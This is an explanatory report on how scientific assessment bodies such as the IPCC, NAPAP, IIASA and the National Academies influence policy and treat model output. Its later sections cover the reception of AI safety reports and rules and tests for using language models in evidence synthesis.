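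A veto over a timetable also favours one side more than a veto over a sentence does. If governments can't agree on a sentence, they usually drop it, and neither side gets what it wanted. If they can't agree on a date, each failed meeting brings the side that wants the reports later closer to its goal, and that side doesn't have to persuade anyone. Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion piece by someone who has worked on IPCC reports for three decades, accuses several governments of using the consensus rule to cause delay. Even if this isn't their motive, the rule rewards them for holding out.

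The IPCC anticipated this problem. The stocktakes take place every five years, but an IPCC assessment takes about seven, so in 2017 governments considered ways to align the two. They could shorten the assessment cycle to five years, lengthen it to ten with an update halfway, or keep it at seven and write special reports for each stocktake. The group that studied these options also deadlocked.

### The US withdrawal and the December session

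Governments in Addis Ababa also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief calls a "serious funding crisis". American delegates stayed away from the Hangzhou meeting in early 2025, as Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reported, and the United States, previously the IPCC's largest funder, left the organization in January 2026. The remaining governments have much less money, but they no longer need American agreement on the wording of future summaries. According to the Bianet article, the IPCC's trust fund could run out by 2028, when the first of the new reports is due under all four options.

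The timetable came up again in November 2026 at the COP31 climate summit in Turkey, where governments failed to agree on a final text that would have covered it. Skea told the summit that the impasse was creating "operational challenges and reputational risks". The suspended session resumed online for three days from 1 December to settle the two remaining items, the timetable and the budget. There seems to be no public account yet of what it decided.

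More than 250 scientists had by then signed an open letter asking governments to overcome their differences. One of them, Zita Sebesvari, a lead author at the United Nations University, told AFP that she would normally have booked her flight to her working group's next meeting, planned for Australia in April, but did not know whether it would take place. The signatories promised to keep working so that the reports would be ready in time. They can finish the chapters without a timetable, but governments must approve the summary at a session, and only they can set its date.

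## Judging whether an assessment changed policy

Suppose the minister reads the flood barrier panel's report in March and announces in September that she will raise the barrier. The report may not be the reason, although the panel would probably take the credit. A storm may have flooded a nearby town in June, or her ministry may have planned the work before it asked for the report. To know whether the report changed her decision, one would have to know what she would have decided without it, which no one can observe.

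### What counts as influence

Clark and colleagues first tested whether an assessment led governments or people below them to adopt different policies or behaviour. They soon widened the test because effects on large environmental problems can be indirect and take years to show. They then also counted changes in people's goals, beliefs and strategies, in the institutions they work through, and in which problems they discuss.

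By that test, the panel could have an effect even if nobody changes the barrier. Parliament might debate coastal flooding for the first time. A lawyer might use the 5% figure to sue a developer who built houses behind the wall. The two main parties might stop arguing about whether the sea is rising and start arguing about who should pay. The wider test includes effects that the narrow one misses, but it is easier to pass because almost any report changes somebody's mind.

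Comparing places that had a report with places that didn't can make reports seem to change policy when they don't. In an invented example, half of 100 coastal towns are worried about floods. Of the worried towns, 80% commission a report, compared with 20% of the others. With or without a report, 70% of worried towns build a wall, compared with 10% of the others. As a result, 29 of the 50 towns with a report build a wall (58%), compared with 11 of the 50 without one (22%). The reports have no effect, and the 36-percentage-point difference arises because worried towns are more likely both to commission a report and to build a wall.

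Researchers studying Brazilian mayors avoided this problem by choosing at random whom to invite to a briefing. Nobody can do that with the IPCC, so most studies reconstruct individual cases. Wendy Torrance did this for the influential 1985 climate assessment at Villach, Austria, and Stacy VanDeveer for the acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe. Clark and colleagues write that both largely credit changes in the political context rather than changes in the assessments. But Liliana Andonova found that people in Poland and Bulgaria responded differently to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and she traced this to how the assessments had been carried out, from data collection to the final report. Political context seems to determine whether anyone is ready to listen, but how well a body carries out its assessment can still affect the response.

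A policy detail that could hardly have come from anywhere but the assessment is better evidence of its influence than timing is. If, after a storm, a minister raises a flood barrier by exactly the height an expert panel calculated, the storm can't explain why the minister chose that height.

### Two efforts on acid rain

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which returns to the ground in rain and can make lakes too acidic for fish. In 1980 the US Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study the problem for ten years. It cost more than $500 million by most accounts, and scientists generally respected its research. Its researchers surveyed lakes and streams across the country and found that acid rain had damaged some of them, particularly in the Adirondack mountains of New York. They found little sign of the widespread forest decline that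 many people had feared.

President George H. W. Bush proposed a law in 1989 to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, and he signed it on 15 November 1990. It required them to cut emissions by about ten million tons a year from their 1980 level, and let them trade permits to do so. NAPAP's final integrated assessment, which was supposed to tell Congress what the research meant for policy, came out in 1991, after politicians had already settled on the size of the cut.

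NAPAP's reputation as good science that arrived too late is a little unfair. The assessment meant to interpret its research for lawmakers did come too late for the law, but its scientists had released drafts and testified while Congress was working on the bill. The law also uses the programme's raw data directly. It defines a power station's 1985 emission rate as the one listed in NAPAP's emissions inventory, which it cites by name and version. Congress needed those rates to work out how many permits some power stations would get.

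In the 1980s, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna with members on both sides of the Cold War, built RAINS, a computer model that European governments used. Clark and colleagues list IIASA, in its work for the European treaty on cross-border air pollution, as an example of an independent scientific body with close ties to policy. IIASA's researchers showed the model to negotiators while developing it, and governments supplied and checked data on their own countries.

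RAINS could search for the cheapest way to protect ecosystems across Europe. If $E_i$ is the sulphur that country $i$ emits, $C_i(E_i)$ is what it costs to hold emissions to that level, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of its sulphur that lands in area $j$, the problem is

$$\min \sum_i C_i(E_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij}E_i + b_j \le T_j \ \text{ for every area } j,$$

where $b_j$ is sulphur from other sources and $T_j$ is the most that area $j$ should receive.

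Reducing the sulphur that reaches a lake can cost less in a country where each tonne of emissions is more expensive to cut. Suppose the lake needs to receive 300 fewer tonnes a year. Country A can cut its emissions for $400 a tonne, but only a tenth of its sulphur reaches the lake, so it would have to cut 3,000 tonnes at a cost of $1.2 million. Country B's cuts cost $600 a tonne, but three-tenths of its sulphur reaches the lake, so it would need to cut only 1,000 tonnes, for $600,000. The model's solution would therefore be to cut emissions in B, but the model could not determine whether B should pay.

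In 1985 governments agreed that each would cut sulphur emissions by at least 30%. For the protocol they signed in Oslo in June 1994, negotiators started from a RAINS scenario that would close 60% of the gap between the sulphur landing on ecosystems in 1990 and the amount those ecosystems could absorb without lasting harm. Each country then took on its own target, which reflected bargaining between governments as well as the model's results. Britain, for instance, promised to cut emissions by 80% from its 1980 level by 2010, about ten years later than the scenario called for.

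The protocol doesn't prove that RAINS made European air cleaner. Britain was already switching from coal to gas, and heavy industry in Eastern Europe had collapsed after 1989, so some governments could promise large cuts that were going to happen anyway. But these changes don't explain why negotiators replaced one flat percentage cut with a different figure for each country, based on where its sulphur lands. They needed a model like RAINS to do that, so the claim that it influenced this part of the treaty is strong.

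The two efforts differed in whom they served as well as in their timing. NAPAP served one national legislature, while IIASA's RAINS model served several dozen governments that needed a shared set of numbers before they could bargain. Still, NAPAP's funding could not make up for its missed deadline, whereas IIASA was in contact with negotiators years before they needed an answer.

### What British MPs know of an IPCC finding

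Changes in belief are easier to measure than changes in decisions, because researchers can ask people what they believe. The IPCC's 2022 report on limiting climate change found that global greenhouse gas emissions had to peak by 2025 for the world to have a realistic chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Kenny and Geese asked members of the British parliament about this finding. It had made headlines in Britain, and several IPCC authors had stressed it in interviews. British politicians were also especially likely to have heard of it, since their parliament had been the first to declare a climate emergency.

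In September and October 2023, a polling company asked 100 MPs for their best guess, from six options, of the date by which emissions must peak according to an IPCC report. Another company asked 2,002 British adults the same question at the end of that year. The question included an explanation of what the IPCC was.

| Year chosen | Share of MPs (weighted) |
|---|---|
| 2025 (correct) | 14.9% |
| 2030 | 30.8% |
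| 2035 | 23.3% |
| 2040 | 11.7% |
| 2045 | 3.0% |
| 2050 | 16.3% |

Among the public, the share who answered correctly was also just under 15%. In similar surveys in Canada, Chile and Germany, the share was lowest in Germany, at 10%. Some of those who chose 2050 may have been thinking of Britain's legal target of net zero emissions by that year.

Someone picking one of the six options at random would be right 17% of the time, so the MPs' score is no evidence that any of them knew the answer. But 69% of the MPs chose one of the three earliest dates, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so many of them seem to have understood that time was short without knowing how short.

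Labour MPs did better than Conservatives, with 27% correct against 8.5%. Voters for the two parties differed in the same direction, at 20% and 8.5%. But the sample included only 32 Labour and 51 Conservative MPs, so only about nine Labour MPs and four Conservatives were correct. For MPs as a whole, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

The survey also left out ministers, who take most of the decisions and by convention can't give opinions that differ from government policy. Kenny and Geese warn that they asked about only one finding and can't say why MPs got it wrong. An MP may know the date but not believe it, or support fast cuts without knowing it.

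The finding was easy to misread. According to the IPCC's summary, emissions peak "between 2020 and at the latest before 2025" in the scenarios that meet the goal. Many people took this to mean that emissions could safely rise until 2025. Kenny and Geese cite a BBC headline as evidence that the finding was a key one, but the same headline calls it "widely misinterpreted". An MP who had read the summary closely would still have picked 2025, as the nearest option, so the confusing wording doesn't excuse the poor score. It does suggest that the IPCC could have written a clearer sentence.

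The IPCC can influence British policy even if MPs score poorly on tests of climate science. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C, the government asked its statutory advisers, the Climate Change Committee, whether Britain's 2050 target was still strict enough. The committee recommended net zero the following May, and it became law in June 2019. The IPCC's finding influenced the law through a few dozen specialists who had read it, and most MPs who voted for the target could have done so without being able to answer questions about the science.

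### The US endangerment dispute

In 2025, two expert reports on the same question came out within two months of each other in the United States, and the government had to decide what to do with both.

The dispute goes back to *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate them. Two years later the agency concluded in its endangerment finding that these gases endanger public health and welfare. Its limits on emissions from cars and trucks depended on that finding.

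In 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, picked four scientists and an economist for a Climate Working Group. This was shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The group's report, published in July, concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed", as quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

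EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding that summer. It argued that the law gave it no authority over climate change and that the science was weaker than it had thought in 2009. It relied heavily on the working group for the scientific argument. *The EPA Doubles Down on Science Denial to Undo Climate Protections*, by NRDC, an environmental group now suing over the repeal, counts more than 25 citations of the working group's report in the proposal.

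The climate scientist Andrew Dessler organised a rebuttal by 85 colleagues, and 114 public health researchers wrote their own. Some of the scientists whose work the group had cited also objected. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, said the group had correctly reported her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide. But it had left out her finding that doubling carbon dioxide lowered the protein in wheat and rice by about 10% and their B vitamins by about 30%, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*.

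The National Academies did their own study in response to EPA's proposal. No agency had asked for it, so they paid for it from two of their endowments, according to the front matter of *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025). They published it on 17 September 2025, within about two months of the proposal. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding had been right and that the evidence for it was now stronger.

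The study's speed and lack of a sponsor made it timely but also exposed it to attack. According to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*, Congress began investigating it before it came out, and James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, called it a "blatant partisan act". The study committee's evidence did not depend on who paid for the work. But the National Academies normally wait for a government to ask for advice, and here they had chosen to respond to one government's proposal, which its supporters could easily see as taking sides.

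Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged the working group's legality in court in August because it had met in secret. The Energy Department claimed that the group fell under an exception for meetings that only exchange facts or information. On the day the Academies published, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, rejected that claim but refused to issue a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025).

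The Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered the Energy Department to hand over the group's records. The advocacy groups had asked him to set aside the department's unlawful actions. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, his final judgment of 30 January 2026 declares that the group was not exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act and that releasing the records had repaired the harm done by secrecy. Young also dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. He didn't rule on whether the group's science was right.

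Two weeks later EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), rests on EPA's reading of the law. EPA now holds that the Clean Air Act covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that only Congress can decide how to respond to climate change. It adds that regulating vehicles would be futile, because eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

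EPA dropped the scientific argument it had made in its proposal. It wrote that it was not relying on the working group's report "for any aspect of this final action", citing concerns that commenters had raised. It also set aside the Academies' report, saying the repeal was "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis within the NAS's purview", according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, still had concerns about the science behind the 2009 finding, but the agency did not think it needed to resolve them.

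Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, the day it was officially published. Many states and cities joined them, while 25 states led by West Virginia asked to join the case on EPA's side. *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) predicts that the agency will struggle because the Supreme Court rejected EPA's reading of the Act in 2007, although the article's author, a law professor, had once argued for that reading.

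*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), published by Watts Up With That?, supports the repeal and complains that the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments by mid-August. In July many of the challengers had asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. Their motion, which Menton quotes, objects that EPA based its futility argument on the working group's report in the proposal, then replaced the report in the final rule with a new analysis the public had never seen. Under the Clean Air Act, courts generally hear only objections raised during the public comment period, when the new analysis was not yet available.

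### What each report changed

Neither report seems to have changed the decision. The administration wanted to repeal the finding before the working group started writing, and repealed it after the Academies had called the evidence beyond dispute. Both reports may have changed the argument, but in different ways.

The working group gave EPA a scientific case for its proposal, but that case lasted about half a year. The group's work also led to a lawsuit that opponents won, prompted scores of scientists to write rebuttals, and gave opponents a complaint about the futility analysis that they still make. If the group was meant to help the repeal survive in court, it may have done more harm than good.

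There is some evidence that the Academies' report made EPA give up the scientific argument. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to disclose the Academies' findings when it makes a rule, so the agency could not have ignored them while arguing about science, as Jody Freeman of Harvard pointed out in E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*. In September 2025, days after the report came out, the lawyer Jeff Holmstead said that EPA could drop its scientific case, according to Bracewell (2025), his law firm. Dessler thinks the agency left out the working group's report because it "couldn't defend it in court". But EPA had at least three other reasons to drop the scientific argument.

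| Possible reason | When it arose | Why it could explain the change |
|---|---|---|
| The Academies' report | 17 September 2025 | EPA would have had to answer it if it argued about science |
| Scientists' comments and rebuttals | After the July proposal | They attacked the working group's report point by point, and EPA cited commenters' concerns |
| The ruling against the working group | 17 September 2025 and 30 January 2026 | Relying on an unlawful committee would have given challengers another argument |
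| EPA's legal strategy | In the proposal from the start | A win on the law would bind later governments |

The last reason might have been enough on its own, because an agency that thought it could win the legal argument had little need for a scientific one. A future government could reverse a scientific finding by commissioning another assessment. But *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes legal experts who say that if the Court agrees that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover climate change, only Congress could restore EPA's authority. All five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, and three of the dissenters remain.

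The Academies' report probably contributed to EPA's retreat, though the agency also had other reasons for it. The report could matter more if the courts reject EPA's reading of the law. The agency would then have to defend the repeal on the facts or abandon it, and it has already given up the only report that supported its side. The Academies' report would be the most recent national assessment of the question. An assessment can therefore have influence even when a government decides against it, because it limits the arguments the government can use if its first one fails.

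### The reception of the AI reports

The AI reports are too recent for a study like Clark's, but there are already a few signs of influence. The clearest for the International AI Safety Report is in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report cites the first full edition. In September 2025, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

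The AI Safety Report probably deserves only a small share of the credit for that law. The senator who sponsored both bills introduced the first in February 2024, before even the interim edition was out, so the report can't have put the subject on his agenda. It may have made a milder version easier to defend. RAINS could be credited with a detail that could hardly have come from anywhere else. SB 53 contains no such detail from the AI Safety Report, partly because the report doesn't recommend policies that a legislator could copy.

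The report's "evidence dilemma" also reappears in the UN panel's first report. This is weaker evidence that the concept has become common ground than such reuse would normally be, because Bengio chairs the earlier report and co-chairs the panel.

Government support is easier to establish than influence. A government can easily nominate an adviser to the AI Safety Report or vote for the UN panel's members, and then ignore the findings. Opposition may be slightly more informative. In 2026 the United States neither nominated an adviser nor voted for the panel's members. It has made the fewest commitments to the two reports, although its government is best placed to act on them because most of the leading AI companies are based there.

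Unlike NAPAP's final assessment, the report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had the advantage of being tied to a specific event, the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. But officials had only five days to read it beforehand. The panel offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages and the full report in English and French. Few governments can have prepared a considered response in that time, particularly those whose officials would have had to translate the rest of the report themselves.

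Egriselda López, the ambassador of El Salvador and one of the meeting's two co-chairs, described it beforehand as the UN's first platform for discussing how to govern AI. The organisers didn't present agreement on rules as its aim. In the same interviews, published by Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), Bengio hoped that more governments would come to understand how AI might develop. Ressa asked of the UN, "will its Member States move?" The report could meet Bengio's standard without leading to any new laws, but it could not meet Ressa's that way.

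Speeches in Geneva praising the panel would show very little, since diplomats routinely welcome reports. Stronger evidence would be a government changing a position it held before July, or two governments that disagree about regulation starting to use the same estimate of what AI systems can do. The panel could make such changes much easier to detect by asking a sample of officials what they believe about a few of its main findings, both now and after the second Dialogue in May 2027. Kenny and Geese had no earlier survey to compare with theirs, so they couldn't tell whether the IPCC had taught MPs anything.

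## How assessment bodies already use the output of machines

A panel estimating the sea-level rise at a flood barrier would get many of its figures from computer models. A climate model divides the air and the ocean into boxes and calculates how heat, wind and water move between them. It produces numbers, and the program contains nothing about the people who might read them. Assessment bodies have been turning such numbers into advice for almost fifty years. They have much less experience with language models, which write fluent text and adapt it to the person asking.

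### The 1979 Charney report

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences to judge the studies linking carbon dioxide to a warmer climate. The meteorologist Jule Charney and eight other scientists met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth's surface by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

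They relied mainly on five model predictions from two groups, one led by Syukuro Manabe at a government laboratory in Princeton and the other by James Hansen at NASA.

| Prediction | Where the panel found it | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | Published paper | About 3°C |
| Manabe 2 | Unpublished manuscript | About 3°C |
| Manabe 3 | Personal communication | About 2°C |
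| Hansen 1 | Research proposal | 3.5°C |
| Hansen 2 | Personal communication | 3.9°C |

Manabe's third run had quadrupled the carbon dioxide, so the panel halved that run's result. It left out a British model because its operators had fixed the sea surface temperature in advance, which largely decided the answer. The IPCC's current ban on personal communications would exclude two of the five predictions.

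The average of the five is 3.1°C, almost the same as the panel's central estimate. An average alone does not show how wrong it might be, so the panel looked at why the groups disagreed. One reason was how the models handled rising clouds. Hansen's model let clouds climb through dry layers without mixing with the air around them, so they carried too much moisture to high altitudes, where it traps heat. Manabe's model probably carried too little. Hansen told the panel that much less moisture reached the upper air when a version of his model used Manabe's method. The models also put the edge of the snow in the wrong place, too near the equator in Hansen's first run and too near the pole in two of Manabe's. This affected the results because melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight.

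Both errors suggested that Hansen's results were too high and Manabe's too low. The panel therefore took Manabe's lowest figure, 2°C, as a lower bound, and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's runs, as an upper bound. It then lowered the bottom of the range by only 0.5°C, because it had found no sign of a strong cooling effect that the models missed. It raised the top by 1°C, because it understood high clouds less well.

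$$2 - 0.5 = 1.5\,^\circ\text{C} \qquad\qquad 3.5 + 1 = 4.5\,^\circ\text{C}$$

The middle of that range is 3°C. Charney and his colleagues admitted that the bounds were "at best informed guesses", but their summary was less clear. It gave the margin as a "probable error", which to a statistician usually means that the true value has an even chance of falling outside it. An official could not have told whether the panel meant that or a much smaller chance.

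The panel also checked the models with a calculation short enough to do by hand. If $\Delta Q$ is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps and $\lambda$ is how much more heat the Earth loses for each degree of warming, then

$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta Q}{\lambda}$$

The extra heat is about 4 watts per square metre. If only the temperature changed, $\lambda$ would also be about 4, and the warming would be 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which halves $\lambda$ and doubles the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice reduce $\lambda$ further, to about 1.7, which gives 2.4°C. Allowing for an error of 0.8 in $\lambda$ gives a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C, nearly the same as the large models' range. The panel also knew this physics well enough to spot a mistake in another group's interim report, which had put the extra heat at 6 to 8 watts per square metre.

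Some of the advice came from outside the models. The models represented the ocean as a shallow layer or as a wet surface that stored no heat. The panel, which included two leading oceanographers, estimated that deeper water could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might notice little until a large change was unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy board that oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The five model runs could not have produced this warning, because it depends on what an official might do after reading that the ocean delays warming.

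A later panel of the National Academies re-examined the same questions and kept the range in 1982. Bert Bolin, one of the nine members of Charney's panel, went on to chair the IPCC, which adopted the range in 1990. A later review, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, found many of the Charney report's conclusions still valid after thirty years. That is a good record for a week's work, but a range whose top is three times its bottom is likely to contain the true value, and later panels may have kept it partly because it was already in use.

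### More models and a wider range

By 2021 the IPCC had results from dozens of models, and they varied more than the previous generation's had. The newest models' estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, ranged from 1.8°C in a Russian model to 5.6°C in a Canadian one.

The models had at least been run on the same experiment. Modelling groups around the world run shared experiments. Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) note in *Background material*, a briefing for an IPCC workshop, that these let authors use results the modellers have already put into a common form. In the experiment for climate sensitivity, each group quadruples the carbon dioxide at once and runs its model for 150 simulated years. Researchers then extend the trend to the point where the planet stops gaining heat, and halve the warming at that point. Because every group follows the same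 procedure, any remaining differences come from the models themselves.

Much of the extra warming in the hottest models came from clouds, as in 1979. Researchers could test whether that warming was realistic by simulating a past climate. During the last ice age the world was about 5 to 7°C colder than before industrialisation. One American model with a sensitivity above 5°C simulated an ice age more than 11°C colder, which suggests that the model responds too strongly to changes in greenhouse gases and ice.

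The authors of Working Group I's report did not treat the spread of the models as direct evidence of the true sensitivity. They combined four kinds of evidence instead: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, ancient climates, and relationships across models between something observable today and future warming. The calculation from recent warming is similar to Charney's:

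$$\text{sensitivity} = F_{2\times} \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F - \Delta N}$$

$F_{2\times}$ is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.9 watts per square metre, and $\Delta T$ is the warming so far, about 1°C. $\Delta F$ is the extra heating so far, about 2.2 watts per square metre, of which $\Delta N$, about 0.6, is still going mostly into the ocean. The result is about 2.4°C. The paper describes this figure as probably too low, because parts of the Pacific and Southern Oceans have warmed less than they eventually will, which has held back warming elsewhere.

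Each kind of evidence allows a wide range of values on its own, but a value has to fit all of them. A sensitivity of 5.6°C is hard to reconcile with the ice age, and one of 1.5°C with the physics of clouds. The best estimate was 3°C, the same as Charney's, and the likely range was 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as his.

For projections of future temperature, the authors still needed the models, but they gave less influence to those that had warmed too fast in recent decades. One method they drew on gives model $i$ a weight of

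$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}$$

Here $D_i$ is the gap between model $i$'s simulated past warming and the observed warming, and $S_{ij}$ is how much model $i$ differs from model $j$. The numerator penalises a poor match with observations, and the denominator stops near-copies from counting twice. Researchers choose the two $\sigma$ values, which set how severe the penalties are.

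Suppose two models each have a gap of $0.5\sigma_D$ and predict 2.5°C and 3°C of warming. A third has a gap of $1.5\sigma_D$ and predicts 5°C, and a fourth is a copy of the third. The plain average of the four predictions is 3.9°C, but the weighted average is 2.9°C.

Weighting can go wrong if a model matches the past for the wrong reasons. A model that overstates both the warming from carbon dioxide and the cooling from air pollution could reproduce twentieth-century temperatures well, then project too much warming once the air gets cleaner. Charney and colleagues warned that adjusting a model to match today's clouds does not guarantee that its clouds will respond correctly to more carbon dioxide. This is a good reason to use ancient climates and cloud physics as well as recent temperatures.

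Researchers who used the same model results as the IPCC without assessing them could easily go wrong. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned that many studies exaggerated future warming because they still gave all the new models equal weight in their averages.

| What people added | 1979 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A common question | The panel halved a result for quadrupled carbon dioxide | All the groups ran the same experiment |
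| Comparison with the real world | Position of the snow's edge | Recent warming, ancient climates and clouds |
| Weighting | One group's results as a lower bound, the other's as an upper bound | Less influence for models that had warmed too fast |
| Wording | "Near 3°C with a probable error of ±1.5°C" | "Likely" 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence |

### Why outsiders could check the models

Charney's panel could trace part of the gap between Manabe's and Hansen's results to the treatment of clouds because each group had written its method down as equations. A modern climate model can have more than a million lines of code, and probably nobody has read every line of one. But a specialist can find the part that simulates clouds, change it, and run the program again to see what difference it makes. Modellers also repeat runs with slightly different starting conditions to see how much of a result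 comes from chance variations in the weather.

Rival models helped because Manabe's and Hansen's groups had built theirs independently, so their agreement on substantial warming counted as evidence. Today's models often share code, so agreement among fifty of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent models would be. Finally, the panel could question the modellers. Hansen's answer about the clouds was not in any publication, and without it the panel would have had less reason to think that his model overestimated warming.

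All of this required people who understood the models well enough to question their results and people who knew what officials needed, and sometimes the same person had both kinds of knowledge. The models did not need to represent a reader.

### Rules for language models

Companies train language models on huge amounts of human text, then adjust them to give answers that people rate highly. Assessment bodies are interested in them mainly because there is too much to read. Skea and colleagues estimate that the number of climate papers doubles every five to six years, so each seven-year assessment has between 2.2 and 2.6 times as many papers to cover as the one before. About as many new studies now appear each year as the IPCC assessed in its first four cycles combined.

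The IPCC has set detailed rules for using AI in one report, on climate change and cities. The co-chairs' guidance of October 2025 includes a seven-page table that classifies uses as permitted, cautionary or prohibited. Authors may use AI to search for papers or translate them if they document and check what it does. Support staff check all submitted text for signs of AI use.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set similar rules for the seventh edition of its Global Environment Outlook, requiring experts to write the report themselves. UNEP also warned that someone could use recordings of the experts to create avatars impersonating them. National Academies Press, which publishes the Academies' reports, has a statement on AI, but the statement covers publishing rather than how committees judge evidence.

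The organisations that set standards for systematic reviews, which search for and combine all the studies on a narrow question, are more open to AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out a joint policy for Cochrane, which reviews medical research, and three similar bodies. Under this policy, review authors decide whether to use AI and remain responsible for the review. According to NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, a university library's guide, they must also demonstrate that the AI will not compromise the review.

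| Rules from | Limits on use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC co-chairs, for the cities report | No AI for writing assessment text, drawing conclusions, summarising or making figures | A form for every chapter |
| UNEP, for the Global Environment Outlook | No AI-generated text in manuscripts; UNEP must approve any other use in advance | In each publication |
| National Academies Press | Human oversight; experts and publishing staff make final decisions | Any substantive use of generative AI |
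| Cochrane and its partners | Human oversight | Any use that makes or suggests judgements |

The IPCC does not seem to have adopted binding rules on AI for its next full assessment. It held a workshop on methods in Reading in February 2026 and expected the recommendations to guide authors (IPCC, 2026). The Panel's general procedures were also due for review, but in March governments postponed the review to later sessions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026*, 2026).

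The briefing for the workshop, which the IPCC has not endorsed, lists judging the quality of a study, resolving a scientific disagreement and assigning the IPCC's confidence ratings among the things that AI "cannot do". Skea and colleagues describe these limits as inherent in how the systems work, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They cite research showing that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident when rating findings, but this tendency can be measured and might be corrected. A better reason for having authors assign the ratings is that governments can question an author about a rating during the approval session.

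The rules are strictest about writing and looser about searching, where readers can't see the result. But authors can't assess a paper they never find. If a search tool favours research in English, a chapter written entirely by people could still miss most of what Brazilian or Indonesian scientists know about their own coasts. *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* treats such choices as political as well as technical, because the IPCC's job includes giving governments a shared basis of fact. A delegate who dislikes a finding might reasonably ask which papers the software left out, and the authors would need to be able to answer.

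Authors who use a language model to select papers would have trouble explaining its choices. The model has no equation for relevance that a specialist could look up, and Skea and colleagues note that its developers can't fully explain why it selected one paper and not another. It may answer the same question differently after an update, and the company may withdraw it halfway through an assessment. Authors can compare rival models, but developers train these on much of the same text, so agreement between them may be weak evidence that they are right.

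### Tests of screening and summarising

In a 2025 preprint, Christian Cao and colleagues tested a system they had built from language models to carry out systematic reviews. It had to decide which papers met a review's criteria. The system found 96.7% of the relevant papers, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. It rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant papers, compared with 98.1% for the human pairs.

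Suppose the flood barrier panel searched 50,000 papers, of which 1,000 were relevant. At these rates, the system would miss 33 of the relevant papers, while the human reviewers would miss 183. The system would also keep about 1,030 irrelevant papers, leaving the panel with roughly 2,000 papers to read instead of 50,000.

It would be harder to find out whether the system had worked as well on sea-level research as it had on medicine. Someone could read 1,000 of the rejected papers, chosen at random, but with 33 relevant papers among 48,000 rejected ones, that person would find none about half the time. This check would reveal a disastrous search, but it probably wouldn't show whether the 33 missing papers had something in common, such as a language or a method. The panel could learn more by giving the system important papers the panel already knew about, including some in other languages,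 and seeing which ones the system missed.

Language models were less reliable at summarising. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the research supported, such as "the treatment works" where the original said "the treatment worked in these patients". Several leading models drew overbroad conclusions in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The odds of an overbroad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overbroad conclusions more common.

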